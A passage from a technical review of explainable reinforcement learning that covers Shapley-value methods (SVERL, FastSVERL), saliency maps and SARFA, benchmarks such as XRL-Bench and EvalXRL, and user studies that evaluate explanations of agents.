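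where $s_C$ stands for the available feature values and $p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)$ is how often the agent is in state $s'$ when it observes those values. This is the conditional approach from supervised learning, with the states the agent visits in place of a dataset.

The outcome version is different:

$$\tilde{v}_s(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[G_t \mid S_t = s\right]$$

In state $s$, the policy $\mu$ uses only the available features and chooses actions with the probabilities $\tilde{\pi}_s^a(C)$. It follows the original policy in every other state. Hiding a feature can therefore change what the agent does, and the formula measures the resulting return.

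The delivery robot shows how far apart the three can be. Suppose half of its decisions come with a low battery and half with a full one, and that a full battery makes immediate delivery certain, for a value of 10. Battery level is the only feature, so its Shapley value is simply the difference between having the reading and not having it. In the low-battery state, the numbers are:

| Target | With the reading | Without it | Shapley value |
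|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of charging) | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Prediction (estimated return) | 7 | 8.5 | −1.5 |
| Outcome (expected return) | 7 | 2.5 | +4.5 |

Without the reading, the robot would charge half the time and deliver immediately half the time, for an average return of $0.5 \times 7 + 0.5 \times (-2) = 2.5$. All three Shapley values are correct. The low reading makes charging more likely and lowers the predicted return, while having access to the reading raises the robot's average return by 4.5. If the company ran SHAP on the value network and concluded from the −1.5 that the battery sensor was hurting performance, it would be wrong, because the sensor improves performance.

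### The road signs

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a self-driving car that passes two junctions, each with a sign showing the direction and distance of the destination. The first sign points right and gives 10 miles, and the second points left and gives 2. Every action subtracts 1 from the return and arrival adds 10, so the expected return is 8 at the first junction and 9 at the second. Turning left at the first junction would put the car on an equally long route. Turning right at the second would take it off the map, ending the run with a return of −1.

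They then consider two possible agents driving the car, Agent A and Agent B, which behave identically when they can see the whole sign but are assumed to behave differently when part of it is missing. Agent A follows the direction if it can see it and otherwise chooses a turn at random. Agent B can work out the correct turn from either the direction or the distance, and chooses at random only if it can see neither.

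For Agent A, seeing the direction at the first junction raises the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to 1, whether or not the distance is already available:

$$\phi_{\text{direction}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-0.5)+(1-0.5)\right] = 0.5 \qquad\qquad \phi_{\text{distance}} = 0$$

For Agent B, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25.

At the first junction, the sign determines the action, but neither feature contributes to the outcome because both turns lead to a return of 8. At the second junction, a random turn has an expected return of $0.5 \times 9 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 4$, so the sign adds 5. Agent A's direction feature gets all 5, while Agent B's features get 2.5 each.

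SVERL's conditional approach gives the same results as Agent B. The Shapley value of each feature, with behaviour measured for the turn the car takes, is then:

| Junction | Behaviour | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second | +0.25 | +2.5 | +0.25 |

The match with Agent B reveals a weakness in the conditional approach, which would give distance half the credit even if the car's network did not use it. The car only ever encounters two signs, so the distance alone is enough to identify the junction. The marginal approach would give distance no credit, but only by showing the network a sign that points right at 2 miles, which does not exist on this map. Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional approach because a policy's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret. That is reasonable if the aim is to find out which information is associated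 with a decision, but an engineer who wants to know whether a faulty distance display would change the car's decisions needs the marginal approach.

Classifiers have the same problem with correlated features, but for an agent the correlations themselves depend on the policy.

### Why a value function or policy is not enough

Earlier researchers had applied the SHAP software directly to policies or value functions. Beechey and colleagues explain that a value function is a problematic choice because it estimates the return of the original policy, which has access to every feature. Withholding a feature from the value function's input changes the estimate but not the agent's behaviour. The resulting Shapley values explain the value function's predictions and can mislead anyone who reads them as explanations of the agent's performance.

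Shapley values computed for a value function can assign importance to a feature that affects neither the agent's actions nor its return. In a small grid world, the best move is north from all four squares. Two squares have a value of 8, and the two nearer the goal have a value of 9. In one of the farther squares, the row coordinate gets a Shapley value of −0.5 because it shows that the agent is farther from the goal. An agent that could not see its coordinates would still go north and earn 8.

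Shapley values applied to the value function can also miss features that a person would easily see are important. In tic-tac-toe, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so the value of every state is 0. All nine squares then have a Shapley value of 0, even when the opponent has two in a row and the agent must block immediately. The outcome version correctly gives the coordinates no contribution in the grid world and gives the opponent's two squares the highest contributions in tic-tac-toe.

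Applying Shapley values to a policy explains the agent's choices, but not how much they affect the return. In one square of another grid world, the column coordinate contributes more than the row coordinate to the probability of the best move. But the two contribute equally to the return, because knowing only the column also makes the worst move more likely. A feature can have a negative outcome value if knowing it without the others makes a bad action more likely.

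When a policy outputs action labels, a more basic mistake is to average them. If north is action 0 and east is action 2, their average is action 1, which could be south. SVERL averages action probabilities instead.

Researchers who use XAI often average local attributions to get a global one, which also needs care. Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's average contribution to the probability of a given action is always zero when states are weighted by how often the agent visits them. In the road-sign example, direction contributes +0.25 to the probability of a right turn at the first junction and −0.25 at the second. Outcome contributions need not cancel.

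People can invent reasons for Shapley values even when the values are correct. In the 2025 paper, Beechey and colleagues report that they accidentally swapped two features' contributions in the 2023 paper's taxi example and then interpreted the swapped numbers. They say their original discussion was not entirely incorrect, but considered only some of the ways the features interact. If the method's designers can plausibly explain the wrong numbers, its users probably can too.

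### How much of the method transfers

People who consider XRL ordinary XAI can cite much of SVERL as support. The formula and the four conditions transfer unchanged, and the behaviour version treats action probabilities just as SHAP would treat class probabilities. The outcome version also has a partial precedent, since Covert and colleagues used Shapley values in 2020 to divide a supervised model's accuracy, rather than its predictions, among its features. The difference between what a model outputs and how well it performs is therefore not unique to agents.

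The new part is calculating $v(C)$ for outcomes. A classifier's accuracy without a feature depends on the model and a set of labelled examples, whereas an agent's return depends on where the altered action leads, how the environment responds and what the policy does next, all of which someone has to simulate or learn. The ordinary XAI labels also don't show which target was chosen, since all three explanations of the robot's battery level are local and post-hoc. This is good evidence for a classification that uses the parts of reinforcement learning, but much weaker evidence for a separate branch.

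None of this requires the agent to have learned by trial and error. In most of the 2025 paper's examples, a planning algorithm called value iteration computed the policy. On this point, the evidence supports organising the field around sequential decisions.

### The cost of computing Shapley values

With $n$ features there are $2^n$ subsets, and each one requires an average over states. Beechey and colleagues explained an agent playing Minesweeper on a 4 × 4 board, with 16 features and about 175,000 states. One exact explanation can involve $2^{16} \times 175{,}000$ terms, or more than 11 billion, which they describe as the limit of what is feasible. Explaining outcomes is harder still, because each combination of a state and a subset defines a different policy whose return has to be estimated.

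Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the cost by training neural networks to estimate the answers. Their method, FastSVERL, adapts a technique for classifiers called FastSHAP and works in stages:

1. One network learns to predict the policy's action probabilities from states with some features masked. It cannot recover the exact probabilities from partial information, so it learns their average, which is the $v(C)$ needed for behaviour.
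2. For outcomes, another network estimates returns. It takes the state to be explained and the subset of features as extra inputs, so one network covers all the altered policies.
3. A final network learns to output the Shapley values of every feature in a state at once.

They checked the outcome explanations against exact values in a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with eight features and 53 states. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 at every stage, though errors from earlier stages made later stages less accurate. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which would be large beside a contribution of 0.25, so staying below that threshold does not guarantee a reliable explanation.

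In larger versions of the game, training took about as long with 36 features and at least 280 billion states as with 24 features and at least 43 million states. Nobody can compute exact values at that size, so the low final error shows only that the last network matched the approximations it learned from, which may be wrong.

A variant for behaviour explanations replaces the first network with a single randomly sampled state at each training step. In the small game, this halved the total training time and improved accuracy. FastSVERL can also learn while the agent is still learning, but its explanations became inaccurate when the policy changed quickly, unless the explanation networks received ten or more updates for each policy update. Large continuous state spaces remain difficult because the agent's experience covers them sparsely.

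### Saliency maps and SARFA

An Atari screen has thousands of pixels, and researchers usually explain agents that play from the screen with saliency maps. Saulières notes that most experiments on saliency maps for agents used Atari games. In the method of Greydanus and colleagues, which blurs one patch of the screen at a time, the saliency of the patch around pixel $(i,j)$ at time $t$ is

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \right\rVert^2$$

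Here $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the patch blurred in the latest frame, and $\pi_u$ is the network's list of action scores before it converts them to probabilities. The second map replaces the action scores with the estimated return. In SVERL's terms, the first map concerns behaviour, the second concerns prediction, and neither measures outcomes.

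The formula adds up changes in the scores of all actions, including ones the agent did not choose. It can give a patch high saliency even when blurring the patch has no effect on behaviour, because a blur that raises every action's score by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. Greydanus and colleagues used the raw scores because these produced sharper maps.

To test the method, they added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that showed which action an expert agent would probably take. They trained some networks with these hints and others with random hint pixels. The two groups played indistinguishably, but the maps clearly showed which networks relied on the hints. In a survey of 31 students, 35.5% correctly judged the network without useful hints to have the more robust strategy before seeing the maps, and 58.1% did so afterward.

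This is a success, but in a case that suits the ordinary XAI view. The networks learned to copy the expert by supervised learning, so they were trained as classifiers as well as structured like them, and the only question was which part of the input they used.

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, wanted maps that explain only the chosen action. In one chess position, removing White's queen makes every move worse, so earlier methods highlight the queen even though it plays no part in the chosen tactic. Their method, SARFA, starts by turning action values into relative ones:

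$$P(s,\hat{a}) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat{a})}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}} \qquad\qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat{a}) - P(s',\hat{a})$$

where $\hat{a}$ is the chosen action and $s'$ is the state without the feature. If removing the queen lowers all action values equally, $\Delta p$ is zero. SARFA also calculates $D_{KL}$, which measures how much the removal changes the relative values of the other actions. It combines the two as

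$$K = \frac{1}{1+D_{KL}} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

A feature therefore scores highly only if removing it hurts the chosen action and leaves the comparison among the other actions largely unchanged.

Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 skilled players, showing each puzzle either with a saliency map or without one.

| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
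| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues' method | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

Puri and colleagues write that Iyer and colleagues' maps were marginally better than none, but by their own figures these maps did the most harm. SARFA clearly gave the players useful hints, but this doesn't show that its maps accurately describe how the program chose its move, since a good hint could point to pieces that hardly affected the program's choice.

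The chess program was Stockfish, which chose its moves by searching ahead and was not a reinforcement learning agent. SARFA could still be applied because it needs only action values, whatever their source. It tests features by removing them one at a time, so it cannot show that a move depended on an empty square, and it can miss combinations of features. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) objects that perturbation methods in general lack faithfulness, and proposes learning a mask that keeps as little of the state as possible while preserving the policy's output.

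### Testing the claims people draw from saliency maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims in 11 papers that researchers had made about agents using saliency maps. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

They then tested three claims of their own, using versions of the Atari games Breakout and Amidar that let them change the game itself. Blurring pixels can produce a screen that the game could never show, but moving a wall of bricks produces a valid screen and preserves whatever a person thinks the agent has noticed.

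Agents playing Breakout often knock a tunnel through the bricks and bounce the ball above the wall, and the tunnel is salient when they do. This suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If it has, a tunnel should stay salient when the wall moves sideways, but saliency weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

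In the maze game Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, which suggests that the agent used the score as a guide. Atrey and colleagues changed the display in four ways, for example by fixing it or setting it to random numbers, and ran 50 samples of each. All four changes affected the reward the agent collected, often because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score closely followed its original pattern. Correlations between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one was statistically significant.

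In Amidar, the five enemies' distance from the agent correlated only weakly with their saliency over 1,000 frames, positively for some enemies and negatively for others. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, the correlations were between −0.063 and 0.039, and none was significant. These results give little support to the impression that nearby enemies were more salient, as if the agent were watching for danger.

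Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but cannot establish them. Their experiments cover only two games and one training algorithm, and do not show that the maps were wrong about the networks. The Breakout network may have responded differently to tunnels on the left and right. If so, the maps were accurate and the human idea of "aiming at tunnels" was mistaken. The Amidar result fits SVERL's distinction between behaviour and outcomes, since the score's saliency did not show how much a change to the score would harm the agent's performance.

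People have misread saliency maps of image classifiers as well as those of agents. They usually use a map of a photograph to claim which part of the image mattered, but they use a map of a game to make claims about the agent's aims and strategies, which extend over many frames. A single-frame method cannot support claims about aims and strategies without further experiments.

### Later tests

More recent work builds such experiments in from the start. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add up saliency over whole objects, such as the ball or paddle, and track the totals throughout training. They use the same set of screens each time, so any change in the totals must come from the network. They also compare agents under controlled conditions, repeat the analysis with other saliency methods and test behaviour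 directly, for example by changing the colours of the bricks in Breakout.

They applied this to four learning algorithms on Atari games, to a customised version of Pong and to simulated human movement. They found that different algorithms produced different patterns of attention, that some agents had learned strategies their designers did not intend, and that some relied too heavily on redundant senses. These patterns corresponded to measurable differences in behaviour. This is much better support than a few selected frames, but the behavioural tests, not the maps, show whether an agent uses a feature.

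*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) addresses the lack of a known correct answer. Maier and colleagues point out that Greydanus and colleagues verified their saliency maps only in the hint-pixel experiment, where they had planted the important feature themselves. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari 2600 as a program whose operations are all known and which gradient-based attribution methods can work through. Both versions of the program exactly reproduce a standard emulator's memory and screen on all 64 games they support.

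Researchers could use this console to test whether an attribution method correctly traces, for example, a change on the screen back to the joystick. Maier and colleagues have shown that such tests are feasible, but have not yet evaluated explanations of trained agents. Also, although the console's mechanism is known, the workings of an agent's neural network would still be unknown. A method that failed on the console would be hard to trust on an agent's policy, though passing would not guarantee that it works on one.

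## How each classification shapes benchmarks and user studies

Testing an explanation requires deciding what it should achieve. If a policy is treated only as a classifier, a good explanation identifies the inputs that produced an action, and software can check this without human participants. If people need to understand an agent's goals and later steps, the test has to cover those too, which usually means recruiting participants. Qing and colleagues found no consensus on how to measure explainability in reinforcement learning.

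Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) built *XRL-Bench*, a benchmark that mostly follows the classifier approach. They call XRL a subset of XAI and sort its methods into the same four families as Qing and colleagues: model, reward, state and task. The benchmark covers only the state family, whose methods score how important each feature of the state was to an action.

It has six environments, all games. In Dunk City Dynasty (a commercial basketball game with 520 features), Lunar Lander, Cart Pole and Flappy Bird, the agent receives a list of numbers. In Breakout and Pong, it receives images of the screen. Each environment comes with a trained agent and a stored set of its state-action pairs, from 3,776 for Breakout to 219,392 for Lunar Lander.

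Seven explanation methods run on the numerical states. LIME, DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP and integrated gradients come from XAI. The saliency method of Greydanus and colleagues and SARFA were designed for agents. Xiong and colleagues added TabularSHAP, which trains an ensemble of decision trees to copy the agent's actions and then computes SHAP values for the trees. All except LIME and TabularSHAP also run on the two image games.

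### The five measures in XRL-Bench

Four measures test fidelity, and the fifth, relative input stability (RIS), tests whether similar states get similar explanations.

| Measure | Change to the state | What it records | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Set the most important features to zero | How often the agent keeps the same action | Low |
| AUM | Set the least important features to zero | How often the agent keeps the same action | High |
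| PGI | Add slight noise to the most important features | Average change in the model's output | High |
| PGU | Add slight noise to the least important features | Average change in the model's output | Low |
| RIS | Change the state slightly | Largest relative change in the explanation | Low |

AIM and AUM stand for accuracy with the important or unimportant features masked. PGI and PGU stand for the prediction gap when important or unimportant features are perturbed. In symbols,

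$$\text{PGI} = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\,|f(x) - f(x')|\,\right]$$

where $f$ is the model's output and $x'$ is the state $x$ with noise added to its $k$ most important features. Xiong and colleagues calculate all four fidelity measures for a range of values of $k$ and combine the results into one score.

The delivery robot shows how AIM and AUM work. Suppose it reads its battery level, from 0 to 1, and the weight of its parcel. It charges if the battery is below 0.3, delivers otherwise, and ignores the weight. Four recorded states have battery levels of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, so the robot charges in the first two and delivers in the other two.

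A correct explanation ranks the battery above the weight. Setting the battery to zero makes the robot charge in all four states, which matches its original action in two of them, and setting the weight to zero changes nothing. With $k = 1$,

$$\text{AIM} = \tfrac{2}{4} = 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{AUM} = \tfrac{4}{4} = 1$$

An explanation that wrongly ranked the weight first would have an AIM of 1 and an AUM of 0.5, which is worse on both.

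The measures identify the right explanation here, but even a perfect explanation cannot reach the ideal AIM of 0, because setting the battery to zero does not hide the information. Zero is a real battery reading, meaning "empty". If the battery had been low in all four states, both explanations would have scored 1 on both measures. The scores therefore depend on which states the agent visited, and so on its policy.

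RIS compares the relative change in the explanation with the relative change in the state. If the battery reading rises 5%, from 0.20 to 0.21, and its importance score rises 10%, from 0.50 to 0.55, the ratio for the battery is 2. RIS is the largest such ratio among nearby states. A low RIS is not always good, because a faithful explanation should change abruptly near a battery level of 0.3, where the robot's action changes. RIS has the same problem with explanations of classifiers.

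### Which methods scored best

These are the methods that Xiong and colleagues found best on each measure, with their scores. IG stands for integrated gradients.

| Environment | AIM | AUM | PGI | PGU | RIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunk City Dynasty | TabularSHAP 0.214 | TabularSHAP 0.894 | LIME 0.954 | LIME 0.274 | TabularSHAP 1.023 |
| Lunar Lander | TabularSHAP 0.116 | TabularSHAP 0.693 | LIME 6.179 | LIME 3.755 | DeepSHAP 2.623 |
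| Cart Pole | TabularSHAP 0.134 | TabularSHAP 0.960 | GradientSHAP 0.655 | IG 0.311 | IG 13.713 |
| Flappy Bird | TabularSHAP 0.331 | SARFA 0.573 | IG 3.104 | TabularSHAP 1.685 | DeepSHAP 7.355 |
| Breakout | DeepSHAP 0.162 | GradientSHAP 0.655 | IG 1.812 | DeepSHAP 0.347 | IG 0.109 |
| Pong | DeepSHAP 0.111 | IG 0.169 | GradientSHAP 2.453 | DeepSHAP 0.699 | DeepSHAP 0.044 |

The two methods designed for agents came first in only one of the 30 comparisons. Xiong and colleagues conclude that perturbation-based methods need a stronger theoretical foundation. The measures may favour some methods over others, so the results do not establish that XAI's general methods explain agents better than XRL's own.

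TabularSHAP explains trees trained to reproduce the agent's actions, and it does best on AIM and AUM, which count actions. The gradient-based methods explain the network's numerical outputs, and they do better on PGI and PGU, which measure changes in those outputs. For every agent except the basketball player, these outputs are action values, so PGI counts features that raise all the action values equally. SARFA was designed to ignore such features, so its low PGI in some games could mean it worked as intended.

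AIM and AUM also give every state equal weight, which was the problem in Bastani and colleagues' corridor example. The Flappy Bird agent does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps, but one missed flap can end the game. For every method except TabularSHAP, masking the features rated important changed the agent's action less often than masking those rated unimportant. Xiong and colleagues had working environments, so they could have run the masked agent and recorded its return.

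The Pong results are even harder to interpret. AUM was between 0.148 and 0.169 for all five methods, and choosing at random among six actions would give about 0.167. Blacking out even the supposedly unimportant pixels apparently disrupted the agent so much that the comparison is of little use for judging the explanations.

### Framing and convenience

Some of XRL-Bench's design follows from treating XRL as ordinary XAI, which makes sense if an agent is a kind of classifier. Its AIM and AUM measures adapt a test in which researchers hid words from a text classifier, and its other three measures also come from XAI. In the example code, the explanation method receives only states and actions, although the stored data include rewards.

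The benchmark more likely leaves out three of the four families for convenience than because it is based on ordinary XAI. Every method in the state family produces one number per feature, so the same code can score them all, but a video clip or a table of expected rewards has no features to mask. A benchmark based on ordinary XAI could easily have included decision trees, which belong to the model family and are a standard XAI tool.

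Xiong and colleagues left out human evaluation partly because it takes extra time and people and because results vary with the testers' skill. They also worry that people may favour a persuasive explanation over an accurate one. That is a good reason to measure fidelity separately, but not to skip human evaluation.

TabularSHAP was tested in practice on agents that control fighters in the game Naraka: Bladepoint. The agents kept attacking twice before using a special skill, when an expert would attack once. TabularSHAP showed that an agent had skipped the skill at one step because the game listed it as unavailable. Engineers traced this to a programming error that made the game treat a fighter as off the ground after an attack. Once they fixed it, the agents learned the expert sequence. This is a useful success for feature attribution, but it is only one case, and nobody checked how quickly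 engineers would have found the error without the tool.

An earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021), was even narrower because it compared methods within one type of saliency map. Researchers proposing a new method sometimes combine a fidelity test with a small human study. *CausalXRL*, for example, also reports an exploratory study in which experts found its causal graphs useful for inspecting strategies in the game MicroRTS.

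### Two early user studies

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), the study of 124 non-experts that Dazeley and colleagues cite, compared saliency maps with reward decomposition. The researchers built a simple strategy game in which an agent chose which quarter of the map to attack. One group saw only the game, a second also saw saliency maps, a third saw the game with bars showing how much of each kind of reward the agent expected, and a fourth saw both explanations. At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted the agent's choice, then saw what it did, along with any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

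The group with both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the group with neither (p = 0.005). Across all four groups, people who saw reward bars scored higher than those who did not (p = 0.012). The difference for saliency maps was smaller and not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.086).

Prediction accuracy, by contrast, varied widely between decision points, and no group improved over time. At three points, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. Too much information seems to have been part of the problem, since participants with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times in the other three groups combined. If Anderson and colleagues had tested only predictions, they would have had little reason to recommend either explanation.

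Reward bars also helped eight participants spot a fault in the agent that nobody without the bars noticed. The agent predicted large penalties for attacking its own side, even when it was about to attack an enemy. During training it had sometimes attacked friends at random while exploring, and its value estimates still included those attacks after exploration stopped. In practice it attacked friends only when it had no other option, so a test of next-action prediction would probably have missed the fault.

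Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, combined saliency maps with policy summaries. They trained three Pac-Man agents: one with the normal reward, one rewarded only for eating power pills, and one with an extra penalty of 100 for being caught by a ghost. The 133 participants watched short clips of recorded play, chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV or at random, with or without saliency maps. They described each agent's strategy, picked the objects that mattered most to it, and chose which of two agents they would want to play for them.

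Participants who saw the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were significantly better at picking the important objects, and were more satisfied, than those who saw random clips. Without saliency maps, they were also significantly better at choosing the stronger agent. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference, although written descriptions showed a trend towards improvement when the maps were added to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. Most participants did not mention the maps in justifying their answers.

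Huber and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies of image classifiers, in which saliency maps had weak positive effects. Someone looking at a saliency map of a game has to recognise the highlighted object, as with a photograph, but also has to work out how the highlighted area affects the agent's long-term policy. This is fairly direct evidence that an explanation can be less useful for an agent than for a classifier. But the maps in this study appeared in moving video, which is harder to follow than a still image, so the difference may come partly from the video format.

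The study also found a problem with testing "local" explanations. Researchers have to choose which states to show, and that choice mattered more than whether participants saw saliency maps. Researchers could therefore credit an explanation with an effect that came from a good choice of states.

### Objective measures for user studies

Many user studies ask participants how well they understood an explanation or how satisfied they were with it. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that these ratings show people's opinions but not whether the explanation helps them do anything. They recommend measuring what people can do, and propose several tests for people checking or debugging an agent.

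| Test | A question about the delivery robot | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | What will it do with a low battery? | Says little about long tasks |
| Goal | Which of these goals is it pursuing? | Requires several agents with different rewards |
| Sub-goal | What is it trying to do in the next few minutes? | No agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Counterfactual | What change would make it deliver at once? | The smallest change is costly to compute |

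They also suggest recording how long people take. For people who work alongside an agent, they propose measuring how well the team completes its task and how often its members get in each other's way. These team measures do not depend on how the agent got its policy, so they would also suit a wider field that included planners and programmed robots.

Each of these tests is unfair when an explanation gives away the answer. A next-action test can't include an explanation that names the next action, and a counterfactual explanation would give away the answer to a counterfactual question. Reward decomposition labels the rewards, so it could give away the answer to a question about the agent's goal. A study with only one test can therefore compare only some families of methods.

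People can also get the right answer without understanding the explanation. At four of Anderson and colleagues' decision points, at least 75% of the people who saw no explanation predicted correctly. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group with no explanation in every study to detect this. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) had people learn the policies of two simulated robots from demonstrations and then predict how the robots would act in new environments. To stop participants from relying on common sense, Narayan replaced familiar objects with coloured shapes, so that a patch of mud became a yellow square.

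Of the 74 XRL papers Milani and colleagues reviewed for their 2024 survey, only 16 included user studies. In a systematic review of work from 2017 onwards, Dorsch and Moll (2025) found that researchers rarely measured whether people's decisions improved.

### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) used the goal test in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as quickly as possible. Each of the 100 participants answered four questions for each of four types of explanation. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

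| Explanation | What participants saw | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset similarity | A video of the agent acting in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | The rewards it expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Action description | A sentence naming its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| SARFA | A saliency map for its next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

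The two explanations that covered the agent's future did best, which supports the argument that time matters when explaining agents. Only the video was clearly better than guessing for every goal, with accuracy from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating energy pills and ghosts. The reward forecast's advantage came mostly from the agent that tried to lose a life, which participants could identify from a minus sign because only that agent had negative rewards. On the other three goals, accuracy with the forecast averaged about 30%.

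With SARFA, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people considered important for each goal differed from those the network relied on. But SARFA was designed to explain a single action, so a test about goals puts it at a disadvantage. Puri and colleagues had earlier found that SARFA helped chess players solve puzzles.

Participants' self-ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy. They felt they understood the action descriptions, which named the next action in a sentence, almost as well as the videos, but they answered far fewer questions correctly with the descriptions. They rated the reward forecast lowest, even though it had the second-highest accuracy. Participants who were "very confident" with the action descriptions were right only 20.8% of the time. If Towers and colleagues had asked only how well people understood,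 they would have ranked the action descriptions close to the best explanation in the study.

The study had no group that watched plain video of the agent playing, so the success of the videos may show only that watching an agent helps people guess its goal. Some participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, and Towers and colleagues would add attention checks if they repeated the study.

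*Explain Decisions, Not Just Predictions!* (Heinrich, Keshavarzi and Arslan, 2026) compared descriptive, generative and causal explanations of reinforcement learning agents, using a software-based test and a human one. The software-based test revealed problems with the faithfulness of the causal explanations. In the human test, how useful people found each type depended on whether they were trying to predict the agent or understand it.

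The faithfulness result matters most for the view that XRL is a distinct branch, because its supporters strongly emphasize causal explanations. So even people who reject the idea that a policy is just a classifier need fidelity tests. The difference between predicting and understanding is consistent with Anderson and colleagues' results, but Heinrich and colleagues measured how useful people thought the explanations were, and Towers and colleagues showed that people's own ratings can be misleading.

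### Finding and repairing faults

Another way to test an explanation is to break an agent on purpose and see whether people can find the fault. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, describe a 2021 study in which Olson and colleagues used a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship's position. After non-experts looked at counterfactual game states, the proportion who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90%. This test suits debugging better than asking people to predict the agent's next action, because someone can predict a faulty agent perfectly without realising anything is wrong.

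Rachum and colleagues want to go further and measure whether an explanation helps someone repair the agent. In their planned benchmark, EvalXRL, an AI coding agent receives a broken reinforcement learning agent and one explanation method, which it can use as often as its budget allows. It then submits a repaired agent, which gets the score

$$\text{score} = \frac{P_{\text{post}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}}$$

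Here $P$ is the agent's performance after the repair, before it, or with no fault. The main score cannot go below 0 or above 1. If a faulty delivery robot averages −2 on a low battery, a healthy one 7 and the repaired one 4.75, the score is $6.75 / 9 = 0.75$. If the coding agent can raise the robot's average to 2.5 without any explanation, that repair scores 0.5, so the explanation method gets credit only for the remaining 0.25.

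The planned faults include a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high, a cooling system trained on summer weather but used in winter, and a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99. Rachum and colleagues also plan to give the coding agent a plain description of the fault as a comparison. They predict that at least one explanation method will make repairs worse for at least one fault, by drawing attention to a real symptom that did not cause the problem.

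EvalXRL would use the agent's return more directly than XRL-Bench does, and it could score a decision tree, a set of video clips and a table of rewards on the same scale. But as of August 2026, it was only a design. Some of the faults may also be too easy to find, because a coding agent with access to the training code could probably identify a wrong discount factor without any explanation. That would leave little room for any explanation method to improve the result.

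### Comparing methods from different families

Several studies have compared methods from different families on one task. Anderson and colleagues compared a state explanation with a reward explanation, and Huber and colleagues combined state explanations, in the form of saliency maps, with policy summaries. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) replaced the saliency maps with reward decomposition because the maps had helped so little. Towers and colleagues tested the widest range of methods, but none of these studies included a surrogate tree.

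A fair comparison would need the same agent for every method. Reward decomposition makes this harder because the other methods would also have to explain an agent trained with a split reward. Every group should see the same situations, because otherwise the choice of clips could determine the result. One group should see no explanation and another plain video, so researchers can tell what each explanation adds.

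The researchers would also need to agree on what they were explaining. *BXRL* (Rachum et al.) points out that when papers leave their explanation target unclear, several methods are hard to apply to the same phenomenon. Since a method can do well on one target and badly on another, the comparison should include several tests, such as predicting an action, identifying a goal and finding a fault. A separate fidelity check would show whether an explanation that helped people was also accurate.

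A user study that compared four explanation methods, plain video and no explanation on three tests would be expensive. If each participant took only one test, it would need 18 groups, or 558 participants with 31 people per group, as in Anderson and colleagues' study. Cost is a large part of the case for using AI coding agents in EvalXRL, but an explanation that helps a coding agent may not help a person. Rachum and colleagues suggest checking this by interviewing about 12 people with software engineering experience.

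## Explaining one decision, a whole trajectory or a recurring behaviour

The delivery company could ask about one decision (why its robot charged at noon), one trajectory (which decisions made this morning's run late) or one recurring behaviour (why the robot always charges first even though its new batteries rarely fail). Most XRL papers explain single decisions or whole policies, as the pooled count suggested. A recurring behaviour shows up in many runs but makes up only part of a policy, so it fits neither group.

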